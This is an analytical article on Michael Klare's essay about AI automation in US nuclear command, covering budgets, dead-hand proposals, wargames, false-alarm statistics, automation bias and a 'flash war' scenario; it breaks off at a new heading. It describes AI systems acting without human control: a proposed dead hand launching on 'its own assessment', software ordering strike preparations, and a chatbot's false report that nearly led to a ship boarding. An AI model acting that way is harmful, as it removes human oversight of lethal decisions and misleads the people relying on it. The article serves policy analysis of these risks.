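# Michael Klare's "'Skynet' Revisited" and the automation of nuclear command

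## Klare's essay and the command system it describes

Michael T. Klare's *'Skynet' Revisited* is an essay about automation in the system through which an American president would learn of a nuclear attack and order a response. It appeared in April 2020 in *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association. Klare argues that humans may keep "the final authority to launch nuclear bombers and missiles", but that machines relying on artificial intelligence (AI) will do most of the work of assessing an enemy's actions and intentions and narrowing down the possible American responses. A president could then be the only person able to order a launch but still depend on software to describe the threat and select the options.

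Klare held a joint professorship of peace and world security studies at five Massachusetts institutions from 1985 to 2018, and is now professor emeritus at one of them, Hampshire College. He is also a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association and defense correspondent of *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine. The essay was the fourth in his series "Arms Control Tomorrow", which covered new military technologies one at a time. The first three essays covered autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks.

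In the preface to *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), a report that collects the series, Klare recalls a conference at Georgetown University in September 2019. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had just spoken for half an hour about the benefits of military AI. Klare asked whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command and control. Shanahan said he did, and called it the "one area where I pause". Klare quotes that answer in the 2020 essay but does not mention that he had asked the question.

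### How a warning travels

The system is called NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the sensors, communication links, command posts and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear policy and plans, lists the system's parts.

If an intercontinental ballistic missile leaves its silo in Russia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines, and large fixed radars detect the missile itself later in its flight. The signals go to command posts such as the National Military Command Center and the operations center of U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Officers there determine whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading, a process the Pentagon calls attack characterization.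 The president then confers with senior advisers about the responses that planners have prepared. If the president orders a strike, satellites, ground transmitters and relay aircraft carry the order to the crews who execute it from missile launch control centers, submarines and bombers. Airborne command posts can take over if an attack destroys the ones on the ground. For an intercontinental missile, all of this has to happen within half an hour at most, and Klare expects newer weapons to leave much less time.

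NC3 is a network of more than 200 separate programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. Because it is not a single computer that could be put in charge, "automating NC3" can mean very different things depending on which programs are automated.

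### Detect, advise, launch

A machine might do three jobs along that route. Detecting means turning raw satellite and radar signals into a warning. Advising means interpreting the warning and offering the president possible responses, without giving the order. Software that does this for a commander is called a decision-support system. Launching means giving the order or executing it.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. Klare's essay is about a gap in this safeguard. A rule that a person must approve every launch still permits any amount of automation in detection and advice.

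Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop ranked the risks similarly. They saw little danger in using AI for maintenance, force management and early warning, and more in using it for planning, targeting and decision support. The Federation itself recommended keeping AI out of launch authority entirely.

A few months after the essay, Klare explained how advice from algorithms could turn into decisions. *The Pentagon’s Next Project* (2020), an article for general readers, discusses the Congressional Research Service's suggestion that algorithms might one day give commanders "a menu of viable courses of action". Klare argued that commanders with no time to study the battle themselves will come to depend on the algorithm's analysis and "may simply find themselves endorsing decisions made by machines", even though such a menu seems to leave the choice with people. This is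 a prediction about how people behave under pressure, so no list of Pentagon programs could confirm or refute it.

### The plans and the money

Klare was reacting to a program to rebuild NC3. In its 2018 review, the Department of Defense described the system as a Cold War legacy, "last comprehensively updated almost three decades ago", and as newly vulnerable to cyberattack and anti-satellite weapons. The department set out seven initiatives, most of which concern improvements such as tougher satellites, better radars, new transmitters and clearer lines of responsibility.

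The initiative that matters for Klare's argument is titled "Advance Decision Support Technology". He describes this technology as algorithms that assess enemy intentions and devise countermoves for commanders to choose from. The department described the initiative more modestly, promising to adapt new technologies "for information display and data analysis" in support of the president and senior leaders. That could grow into what Klare describes, or it could just mean better screens.

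Klare concedes that neither the 2018 review nor the budget documents that followed from it name increased automation as a specific objective. He offers two reasons. Much of the existing system, such as its launch-detection radars, is already automated, and its replacement will be too. Many of the decision-support tools are also still at an early stage. He still expects advances in AI to benefit nearly every part of the upgrade. His reasons for the omission are reasonable, but they leave the nuclear plans themselves as thin evidence for his thesis. He relies mostly on a project for conventional forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), through which the Pentagon means to connect the sensors and forces of all the US services in one computer-driven network.

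The budgets indicate how much rebuilding was under way but give little evidence about automation. Klare opened his essay with the Pentagon's fiscal 2021 request for $28.9 billion to modernize the nuclear complex, including $7 billion for NC3, more than for any one bomber, submarine or missile. Both numbers match the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Proposal* (2020). But a month earlier, in the same journal, Kingston Reif's *U.S. Nuclear Budget Skyrockets* (2020) had put the NC3 request at $4.2 billion, a figure that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces to the Pentagon's budget overview. At that size, NC3 would rank just below the new Columbia-class submarine, at $4.4 billion.

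Reif also treats the $28.9 billion as money to both sustain and modernize the arsenal. The White House's *FY21 Fact Sheet National Security* (2020) supports this reading, since it assigns only $17.7 billion of the total to new delivery systems and NC3 improvements. Klare called the $28.9 billion twice the previous year's request, but on Reif's numbers the Pentagon's nuclear spending would have risen by about a sixth over its 2020 level. Klare was probably comparing totals that covered different things.

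For the longer run he relied on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects the cost of nuclear forces for Congress every two years. The 2020 essay gives $77 billion as the ten-year cost of modernizing NC3, and Klare's *AI Goes to War* (2026) gives $154 billion. The first figure comes from the CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* (2019) and the second from its *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025). But both totals cover operating and maintaining the systems, which include early warning, as well as modernizing them. The 2025 report puts modernization alone at $79 billion, about half of Klare's figure.

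The two totals cover the same categories six years apart, though, and the later one is exactly double the earlier, before adjusting for inflation. More than half of the increase is for early warning, which rose from $34 billion to $78 billion, and the Congressional Budget Office mentions new Space Force plans for many more missile-warning and tracking satellites. Klare's argument is mainly about advice rather than detection. Advice may cost very little by comparison, and these budget categories do not list it separately.

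### What was already automatic

Some of this automation is old. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States already uses "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules people have written, to combine data from several command centers for early warning. It is probably also exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data for itself. Workshop participants pointed out that much of the network is too old to run modern AI, so five years after Klare's essay, most of the system he worried about did not yet exist.

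The Soviet Union had gone further during the Cold War. Its leaders feared an American first strike that would wipe them out before they could respond, so they ordered a dead hand called Perimeter, a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even after an attack had killed the national leadership or cut it off. By Klare's description, if Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion and received no signals from Moscow, it would inform launch officers, who then had authority to retaliate without further instruction. The decision to fire was therefore left to the officers, although Klare introduces Perimeter as a system "intended to launch Soviet missiles" without instructions from Moscow, which makes it sound fully automatic.

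On that account, detection and the handover of authority were automatic, but the launch still depended on people. Perimeter kept a human in the loop in the strict sense, but that human was a launch officer cut off from the capital and acting on a machine's report. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore does not specify who decides or how much that person knows. In his August 2020 article, Klare called Perimeter "semi-automatic", which is right, but he did not mention the launch officers. He also cites Russian media accounts that the system still exists and uses some form of AI, but he does not say what the AI does. It matters a good deal whether it filters sensor data or judges when Moscow has fallen silent.

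### Skynet and the other films

The Skynet of the title is the computer in *The Terminator* (1984) that controls American nuclear weapons and starts a nuclear war to eliminate humanity. Klare pairs it with two earlier films in which a machine can also use nuclear weapons on its own. In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a "doomsday machine" that will detonate automatically if American nuclear forces attack. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenage hacker sets off a military supercomputer, the WOPR, which mistakes World War III for a game and tries to fight it alone.

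Klare mentions the films but writes that none of the plans then before the Pentagon "resemble anything quite like the WOPR or Skynet". He says the plans do contain "essential building blocks" for a highly automated system that will gradually reduce the human role. The essay is mostly about officials handing over the thinking to machines, though its headline suggests a warning about machines that seize the weapons. The phrase "building blocks" still connects the plans to the films, since it implies a direction that the official documents do not state. In August 2020, Klare went further and imagined a future JADC2 misreading enemy moves and ordering a nuclear strike, which is much closer to Skynet than anything he had attributed to the Pentagon's plans in April.

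### The essay among Klare's other writings

Klare developed this argument in several articles between 2018 and 2020. In December 2018 he published "Alexa, Launch Our Nukes!" on the website TomDispatch, which *The Nation* reprinted as *Alexa, Send Nukes* (2018). It warned of a "creeping automatization" that might eventually reach launch decisions. "'Skynet' Revisited," published in April 2020, linked this concern to specific programs and budgets. An August 2020 article extended it to generals and admirals in conventional war, and a December 2020 article drew the series together and discussed how governments might contain the new technologies.

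The Arms Control Association's report of February 2023 includes a revised version of the essay as its fifth chapter, under the same title. Klare opened it with newer budget figures of $15.4 billion for nuclear modernization in fiscal 2022, including nearly $3 billion for NC3. These are roughly half the sums he had given for 2021, which again suggests that the earlier figures covered more than modernization. He also added material on JADC2, on Russia and China, and on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the White House in 2021. He kept the central claim almost word for word, but his concession about the 2018 review lost the word "not" and now says that the review "did identify increased automation as a specific objective". This must be a mistake, because the sentences after it still explain why automation is missing from the review, so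 the 2020 wording is more reliable.

Klare returned to the subject in July 2023 and again in March 2026, after a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. In the 2026 article he calls nuclear command the military use of AI "deserving of our greatest concern". In 2020 he wanted humans to keep "ultimate control" over the use of nuclear weapons, but by 2026 he wanted them to oversee every step of the decision, including the advice as well as the launch.

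## Why planners are drawn to automation

Before he criticizes automation, Klare sets out its advocates' argument that commanders have too much information and too little time. Satellites, ground radars and surveillance aircraft send them more data than they can absorb, while faster missiles and cyberattacks leave them less time to absorb it. Advocates argue that AI could sift the data, highlight what matters and separate false warnings from genuine ones, then give the president a list of responses to choose from.

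The data problem is the easier one to accept, because people still do much of the sorting by hand. Breaking Defense (2025), a defense news site, reports that real operations centers can rely on staff officers who type in information or read it out over secure phones. Software that carried and sorted data for these officers would save time without judging anyone's intentions. Data overload is therefore a good argument for automating detection, but a weaker one for automating advice.

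### Thirty minutes or five

Klare writes that an intercontinental missile gives its target up to 30 minutes of warning, which in the Cold War left officers enough time to recognize false alarms. Some newer missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could arrive in as little as five minutes. They carry conventional warheads but might also carry nuclear ones, and their likely targets include air defense radars and command posts. In those few minutes, officers would have to work out which kind of warhead was coming and choose a response.

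The comparison exaggerates the change because the two missiles travel very different distances. At five times the speed of sound, a missile needs about five minutes to cover 500 kilometers, the shortest range Klare mentions. An intercontinental missile flies several times faster but has to cross an ocean or the Arctic. Five minutes is realistic for an attack on a base or ship near the launcher, but not for one launched from Russia against Washington.

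Short warning times are also decades old. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but intercontinental missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who advocate automation, give these figures in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) and concede that the compression of decision time "is not a new phenomenon". Ross Andersen, in *The Atlantic* article *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, dates the submarine threat to the 1970s and imagines a launch from the Delaware coast, 180 miles from the White House. American presidents have faced warning times of 15 minutes or less for about half a century, and none of them automated the launch decision in response.

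Hypersonic weapons may still reduce the time available for a decision. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that hypersonic gliders, which ride up on a rocket and then maneuver through the atmosphere, are not much faster than intercontinental missiles but can steer around sensors. Defenders therefore detect them later and may have less than ten minutes to decide. The United States may have more warning than that, because its infrared satellites should detect the rocket's launch, though they could not show where the glider would land.

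Klare's argument about the warhead is stronger. In the Cold War, officers who saw intercontinental missiles coming could assume they were nuclear, but they could not assume this about a shorter-range missile heading for a command post. AI would not help much with this, because a radar track does not reveal what is inside a warhead, however quickly a computer processes it.

It is also unclear how much the lost minutes matter. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, told Matt Field for *Strangelove redux* (2019) that a country whose weapons can survive a first strike can probably cope with changes in missile speed, because "you always have the ability to retaliate". If so, a president can wait before responding. Lowther and McGiffin answer that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps the loss of the leaders and communications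 needed to retaliate. The case for speed therefore depends less on the missiles than on whether leaders and communications would survive an attack.

### An American dead hand

Lowther, then at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and McGiffin, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, drew the most radical conclusion from the shortage of time. They reasoned that deterrence works only if an enemy believes the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out. Russia's new gliders and stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect and might knock out parts of NC3 before the president could act. An enemy who expected that would be less deterred from attacking.

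They saw four ways out:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, and respond afterwards.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike.
- It could station missiles so close to its rivals that they had equally little time, and so more reason to negotiate.
- It could build an NC3 system around AI.

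Under the AI option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that this went beyond Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, since the American system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat". No human would be in the loop during an attack, and the president would have approved the response before anyone knew the facts.

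They were less sure of this idea than their title suggests. They admitted that AI fails often and that it cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. They thought it was best suited to helping people detect an attack and pick a planned option, which would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They wrote that their main concern was shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose. Klare quotes their AI proposal accurately but leaves out the other three options, including survivable forces, which would relieve the pressure without AI.

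The reaction was mostly hostile. Luke O'Brien, in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), argued that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". In October, Lowther complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that critics had attacked a straw man. He said that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers and had offered AI as only one of four solutions. But he did not withdraw the idea. He still found it "easily conceivable" that presidents would have to decide before detecting an attack, and he expected competition with Russia and China to push the United States to adopt technologies its leaders had ruled out. He also thought it unfair to demand perfection from AI when people make mistakes under stress, and proposed layers of checks for both.

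By then Lieutenant General Shanahan, the Pentagon's most senior AI officer, had rejected the idea. He had read the article when he spoke at Georgetown in September 2019, a few weeks after it appeared. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

Shanahan's refusal was clear, but his center had no part in modernizing NC3, so he was not speaking for the people rebuilding it. One of his reasons, "the immaturity of technology today", could also stop applying as the technology improves. His other reason, that this is "the ultimate human decision", does not depend on the technology, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) he still reserved launch decisions for human leaders. At the same 2019 event he described plans to use AI in conventional intelligence analysis and targeting, and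 the Pentagon expected to use AI in command posts before using it in weapons.

### What players chose under pressure

Shanahan gave his answer at a conference, not during a missile attack. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied what people choose when they think they are losing control of their weapons. She and two colleagues at the Naval War College, Schechter and Shaffer, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023).

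Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against the neighbor's NC3 and whether the neighbor had one against the team's, which produced four groups, including one with neither the weapon nor the vulnerability. The researchers deliberately made the weapon extreme, so that it would probably work and would cut off the victim's ability to launch. They acknowledge that such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state builds a very centralized system with few backups.

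No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Teams that had a vulnerable NC3 system but no cyber weapon never used nuclear weapons first, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. But many teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by handing launch authority to lower-level commanders or automating it. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces".

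Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams chose automation. Andersen, who interviewed Schneider, writes that players pursued it "with surprising regularity", though they rarely explained how it would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. He describes the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, but the published sample was much more mixed. In that sample, 18 percent were students or early in their careers, and only 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise. The game is good evidence that the temptation to automate exists, but not of how often real leaders would give in to it.

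The players' motive also differed from the two that Klare reports, which are too little time and too much data. They feared that their orders would not get through, a fear similar to the one that led Soviet leaders to build Perimeter. Faster analysis would not solve that problem. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more pathways and fewer central hubs, which would give leaders less reason to automate.

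### The route through conventional war

Klare's larger worry is automation that nobody has to approve as nuclear policy. The Pentagon is building JADC2 for conventional war. At first it would combine data from many sensors into short summaries for commanders, and Klare expects it to acquire decision-support systems later. If the Pentagon then connects JADC2 to NC3, software designed for conventional battles could shape what leaders believe about a nuclear threat. Klare suggested in August 2020 that the network might eventually take over "most of the functions currently performed by American generals".

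Klare's main evidence for the connection between NC3 and JADC2 is an interview with General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had started rebuilding NC3 when he led Strategic Command. In Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020), a reporter asked Hyten whether NC3 would inform JADC2 or the other way around. Hyten said both would happen and called the two systems "intertwined". He said NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of JADC2 but would also use separate elements because of "the unique nature of the nuclear business", and that the two would need an interface "back and forth".

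Klare takes this to mean that the conventional systems will serve as a model for NC3, become part of it, or both. He also concludes that data about conventional fighting will flow automatically into the computers that assess nuclear threats, and might lead them to raise the alert level. Hyten's words support the connection, and the reporter also noted that nuclear warning data had mostly been separate from conventional military data, which Hyten expected to change.

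Hyten was talking about interfaces and shared data. He said nothing about AI that judges an enemy's intentions or recommends a response. Klare infers that role for AI by combining Hyten's remarks with his own expectations of JADC2. The inference is reasonable, but Hyten did not announce such a plan. Klare reports Hyten's caveat about separate elements but makes little of it. The caveat could matter a great deal, because a shared warning network differs from a shared channel for launch orders, and Hyten did not say which elements would stay separate.

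The link was still on the agenda six years later, when Peter Hays wrote in *On the Precipice* (2026) that NC3 modernization must align with JADC2, which the Pentagon now calls Combined JADC2. Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, also warned against letting other modernization goals weaken the safety and control of nuclear weapons. Specialists interviewed for Michael Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) said it was becoming harder to keep nuclear decisions separate from conventional ones. One of them, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to put AI into NC3.

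### What AI was doing by 2026

Public evidence about AI in American nuclear command consists largely of a few sentences from commanders. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command told the Senate that his headquarters would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement, which Hays quotes at length, Cotton also mentioned opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems, which implies that most of the work lay ahead.

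A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told a House committee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quoted this in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The quoted sentence shows that the headquarters relies on AI for analysis, but not whether any of that analysis is used to produce nuclear warnings or lists of responses.

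In March 2026, Klare wrote that the Pentagon was integrating AI into "every aspect of NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). He expected AI to calculate the paths of enemy missiles, guide interceptors toward them, and then generate possible American responses, from limited counterstrikes to full-scale retaliation. He based this on "what can be determined from unclassified sources", but did not name them.

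The part about interceptors has some support. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Undersecretary Emil Michael asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he would oppose using its Claude model to help shoot down missiles in a nuclear war. Amodei reportedly said he would not. The exchange shows official interest but not a working system, and it concerns shooting down missiles rather than deciding to launch them. Klare offers no comparable evidence for AI that writes the president's options, the use that matters most to his thesis.

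In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also reported continuing progress in some areas, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Correll could still be right that his headquarters depends on AI to read its data, but Klare's "every aspect" is hard to reconcile with their assessment. So far, the documented uses are data analysis at Strategic Command and cyber defense. Klare infers that these uses will lead to AI that interprets an attack and proposes a nuclear response.

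### Would any leader hand over the decision?

The guest commentator in AI Frontiers argues that the discussion starts from the wrong fear, because no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would face public outrage for proposing it, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

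The commentator also doubts that armed forces have much use for AI in nuclear command. AI helps them find and strike moving targets repeatedly, as in the 2026 war with Iran, but nuclear targets are large and planners usually choose them in advance.

This is persuasive as a prediction about launch authority, although Schneider's players show that "never" is too strong. It does not address Klare's concern, because he assumed from the start that people would keep the final decision. Hardly anyone else disputes that either. In a debate about AI in NC3 that Breaking Defense covered in January 2025, neither side wanted AI to decide on a launch. Klare worries about an earlier stage, when software describes the attack and suggests a response. Kimball makes the same point when he calls the human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient".

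The argument about targets comes closer to Klare's concern, since planners who have already chosen their targets need less advice. But the Pentagon expects to change some plans once a war starts. Its 2022 nuclear review, as Hays summarizes it, lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the five essential functions of NC3, and officers might well want AI to help revise plans quickly.

The commentator says that political leaders are too sure of themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. This is the weakest part of the case, because a president cannot see the missiles and has only the system's report to judge by. The commentator also believes that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. If software supplies those ideas, a confident president may adopt them as firmly as an unsure one.

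## How automation could lead to a war nobody intended

Klare's essay describes three ways that automation could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe, up to nuclear use, without any side intending it. Software could report an attack that is not happening, leaders could trust its reports or advice too readily, or two countries' automated systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene. The first two could happen even if a person made every decision, but the third requires machines that give orders.

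### False alarms

Klare gives several reasons to expect errors. Programs that learn from examples pick up biases in those examples and sometimes fail in ways nobody can explain. An enemy can "spoof" them with signals designed to fool them, or hack the network they run on. They also handle context badly. When a rival suddenly moves its troops, a human analyst can use a sense of the political situation to judge whether it is preparing an attack or rotating its forces, but Klare thinks a machine may "tend to assume the worst".

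The danger of hacking is older than modern AI. Christopher Ford (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a special unit in 1982–83 that explored how jamming and false signals could disrupt Soviet nuclear command. Ford, who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, suspects that AI could make such attacks easier. He warns that a country might use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them if it wrongly believed it was under such an attack.

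Klare's most basic objection is that a machine has almost nothing to learn from. Apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, no country has used nuclear weapons in war. He quotes a warning that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate a coming surprise attack. Michael Horowitz similarly told Field in 2019 that training an algorithm for early warning means "relying entirely on simulated data".

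This objection applies more strongly to software that gives advice than to software that detects launches. Countries test missiles and launch rockets into space, so a program could learn from real examples what a launch looks like in satellite data. But no satellite has recorded the days before a nuclear attack, so software meant to judge an enemy's intentions would have to learn from war games or from a theory of how leaders behave.

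The best-known false alarm came on September 26, 1983, at a tense moment in the Cold War. The Soviet warning system registered five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning and told his superiors he believed it was a computer error, which it was. Klare overstates the contrast with machines when he writes that they "are not capable of such doubts or hesitations". Programmers can make software report a probability, wait for a second sensor to confirm the warning, or treat an attack by only five missiles as suspicious. But they would have to think of these rules beforehand, whereas Petrov could use his judgment in a situation nobody had planned for.

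Statistics also supported Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. Real attacks are so rare that even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes on one day in 1,000 years, and that the warning system catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, or 365,000 days, it will give about 365 false alarms and one true one. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 1 in 370, or 0.3 percent. The table shows how this chance changes under other assumptions.

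| Situation (all numbers invented) | Chance of an attack on a given day | Chance of a false alarm on a peaceful day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, one sensor | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Quiet period, one sensor with better software | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| Quiet period, two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 73% |
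| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Better software helps, as advocates of automation say, but a second sensor helps much more if the two fail independently. If one program combines their readings, a single bug or hack can corrupt both, and most of the benefit disappears.

The last row supports Klare's point about context. The same alarm from the same machine is almost certainly false in a quiet month but has an even chance of being real in a crisis, so whoever interprets it has to judge the political situation. A programmer could enter that judgment as a number, but nobody has the data to calculate it. These figures also assume that errors are random, but an enemy who wanted to fool the system could cause a false alarm when its operators were most likely to believe it.

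A false alarm is dangerous only if somebody acts on it, but a president who trusts the warning completely may see no reason to delay a launch, even if the country's nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Klare imagines a president who hears that sensors show an attack and, under pressure to decide at once, accepts the computer's advice to retaliate. He cites a 2018 RAND study's prediction that commanders would trust an AI system's advice at least as much as a human adviser's.

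The evidence that people behave this way comes mostly from outside nuclear command. Field describes a study of airline-style automation in which pilots told researchers that they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning unless something else confirmed it. In the simulator, they believed the warning without any confirmation, and afterwards they said they had seen some. A rule requiring confirmation may therefore not be enough, because these pilots already had that rule in mind, broke it, and remembered following it. Field does not report how many pilots did this, so his summary shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

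More recent research suggests a similar pattern with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from the Wharton business school in which people using these models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

A military example came to light in September 2026. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of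 CNN's four anonymous sources said armed troops were planning to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air.

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to format the findings as a normal intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. Before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation. The Jerusalem Post credits the discovery to an analyst at a special operations command.

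One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that U.S. Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. The chatbot helped one analyst write one report and was not part of a nuclear command system. The boarding it nearly caused would have been a conventional operation.

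The case is still close to what Klare feared, since a machine described a threat incorrectly and people began to act on the description. But only the analyst showed automation bias in the strict sense. The commanders seem to have trusted what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, apparently without knowing that its main finding came from a chatbot. A president could likewise be several steps removed from the software and unable to tell which parts of a briefing came from it. People caught the error, which is evidence that human checks can work, but they had time to reread the report, and a president facing incoming missiles might not.

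### Would a president do better alone?

Ford offers the best defense of machine advice. He argues that a president with AI support should be compared with the same president without it, who might have only a few minutes to choose. Little is public about the options a president would see, but Ford's impression is that planners can offer only a limited set of prepared strikes. If the president wanted to spare some targets and add others, the staff would struggle to produce a new plan in time. An AI tool might be able to produce one, and might also estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of each version. Ford accepts that the decision might still be worse than one made over hours or days with many human advisers. But a president under attack would have neither that time nor those advisers, so Ford thinks well-designed software could allow more moral judgment than the present system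 does.

Ford takes automation bias seriously. He cites press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that proposed people as targets for air strikes. He also cites a report that the Pentagon's Project Maven lets one operator approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. Ford says he cannot tell from the outside whether these operators were careless or just better equipped.

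Ford's argument is strongest when the attack is real. A president who has confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States would probably choose better with good estimates of what each response would do. If the warning is false, any strike would be a catastrophe, however carefully the software had tailored it, and the president most needs a reason to doubt the warning. Ford defends help with choosing targets, while Klare's example of Petrov concerns whether to believe the alarm. A tool that is good at helping to choose targets could still be useless for judging whether an alarm is real.

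### Flash war

Klare calls his third mechanism a flash war, after the "flash crash" on Wall Street. On May 6, 2010, as he describes it in The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*, computer-driven trading set off a fall of about 10 percent in the stock market. In such a crash, large trades by one set of algorithms spark panic selling before human operators can restore order. His 2020 essay applies the idea to nuclear forces in roughly these steps:

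1. The United States, Russia and China automate their command systems without telling each other how the systems work.
2. In a crisis, one country's software misreads the other side's movements and reports that an attack is imminent.
3. That report leads other computers to order preparations for a retaliatory strike.
4. The opponent's software detects the preparations, takes them for an attack, and triggers similar preparations.
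5. Each side's moves now seem to confirm the other's fears, and the cycle speeds up until it ends in nuclear war.

In the third step, computers order forces to get ready, whereas elsewhere in the essay Klare describes them only assessing threats and suggesting responses. None of the Pentagon plans he cites gives a computer the authority to give such orders to nuclear forces.

The comparison with the stock market is weaker for the same reason. The trading programs had permission to trade, and they dealt with each other directly on electronic exchanges. Nuclear rivals see each other only through sensors, and many of the preparations they might detect, such as loading bombers or sending submarines to sea, take hours, which gives people time to step in. But the comparison also understates the danger, because a nuclear explosion can't be undone, while share prices recovered most of their losses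 the same day and an exchange can cancel bad trades.

A slower version of the loop could occur even if people gave every order. Officers on both sides could approve each precaution because their software recommended it, and the other side's software could then report that precaution as a threat. The spiral might take days instead of seconds, so it would not be a "flash war". But it fits Klare's main argument better, since the people giving the orders would be relying on machines for information about what was happening.

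### The systems on the other side

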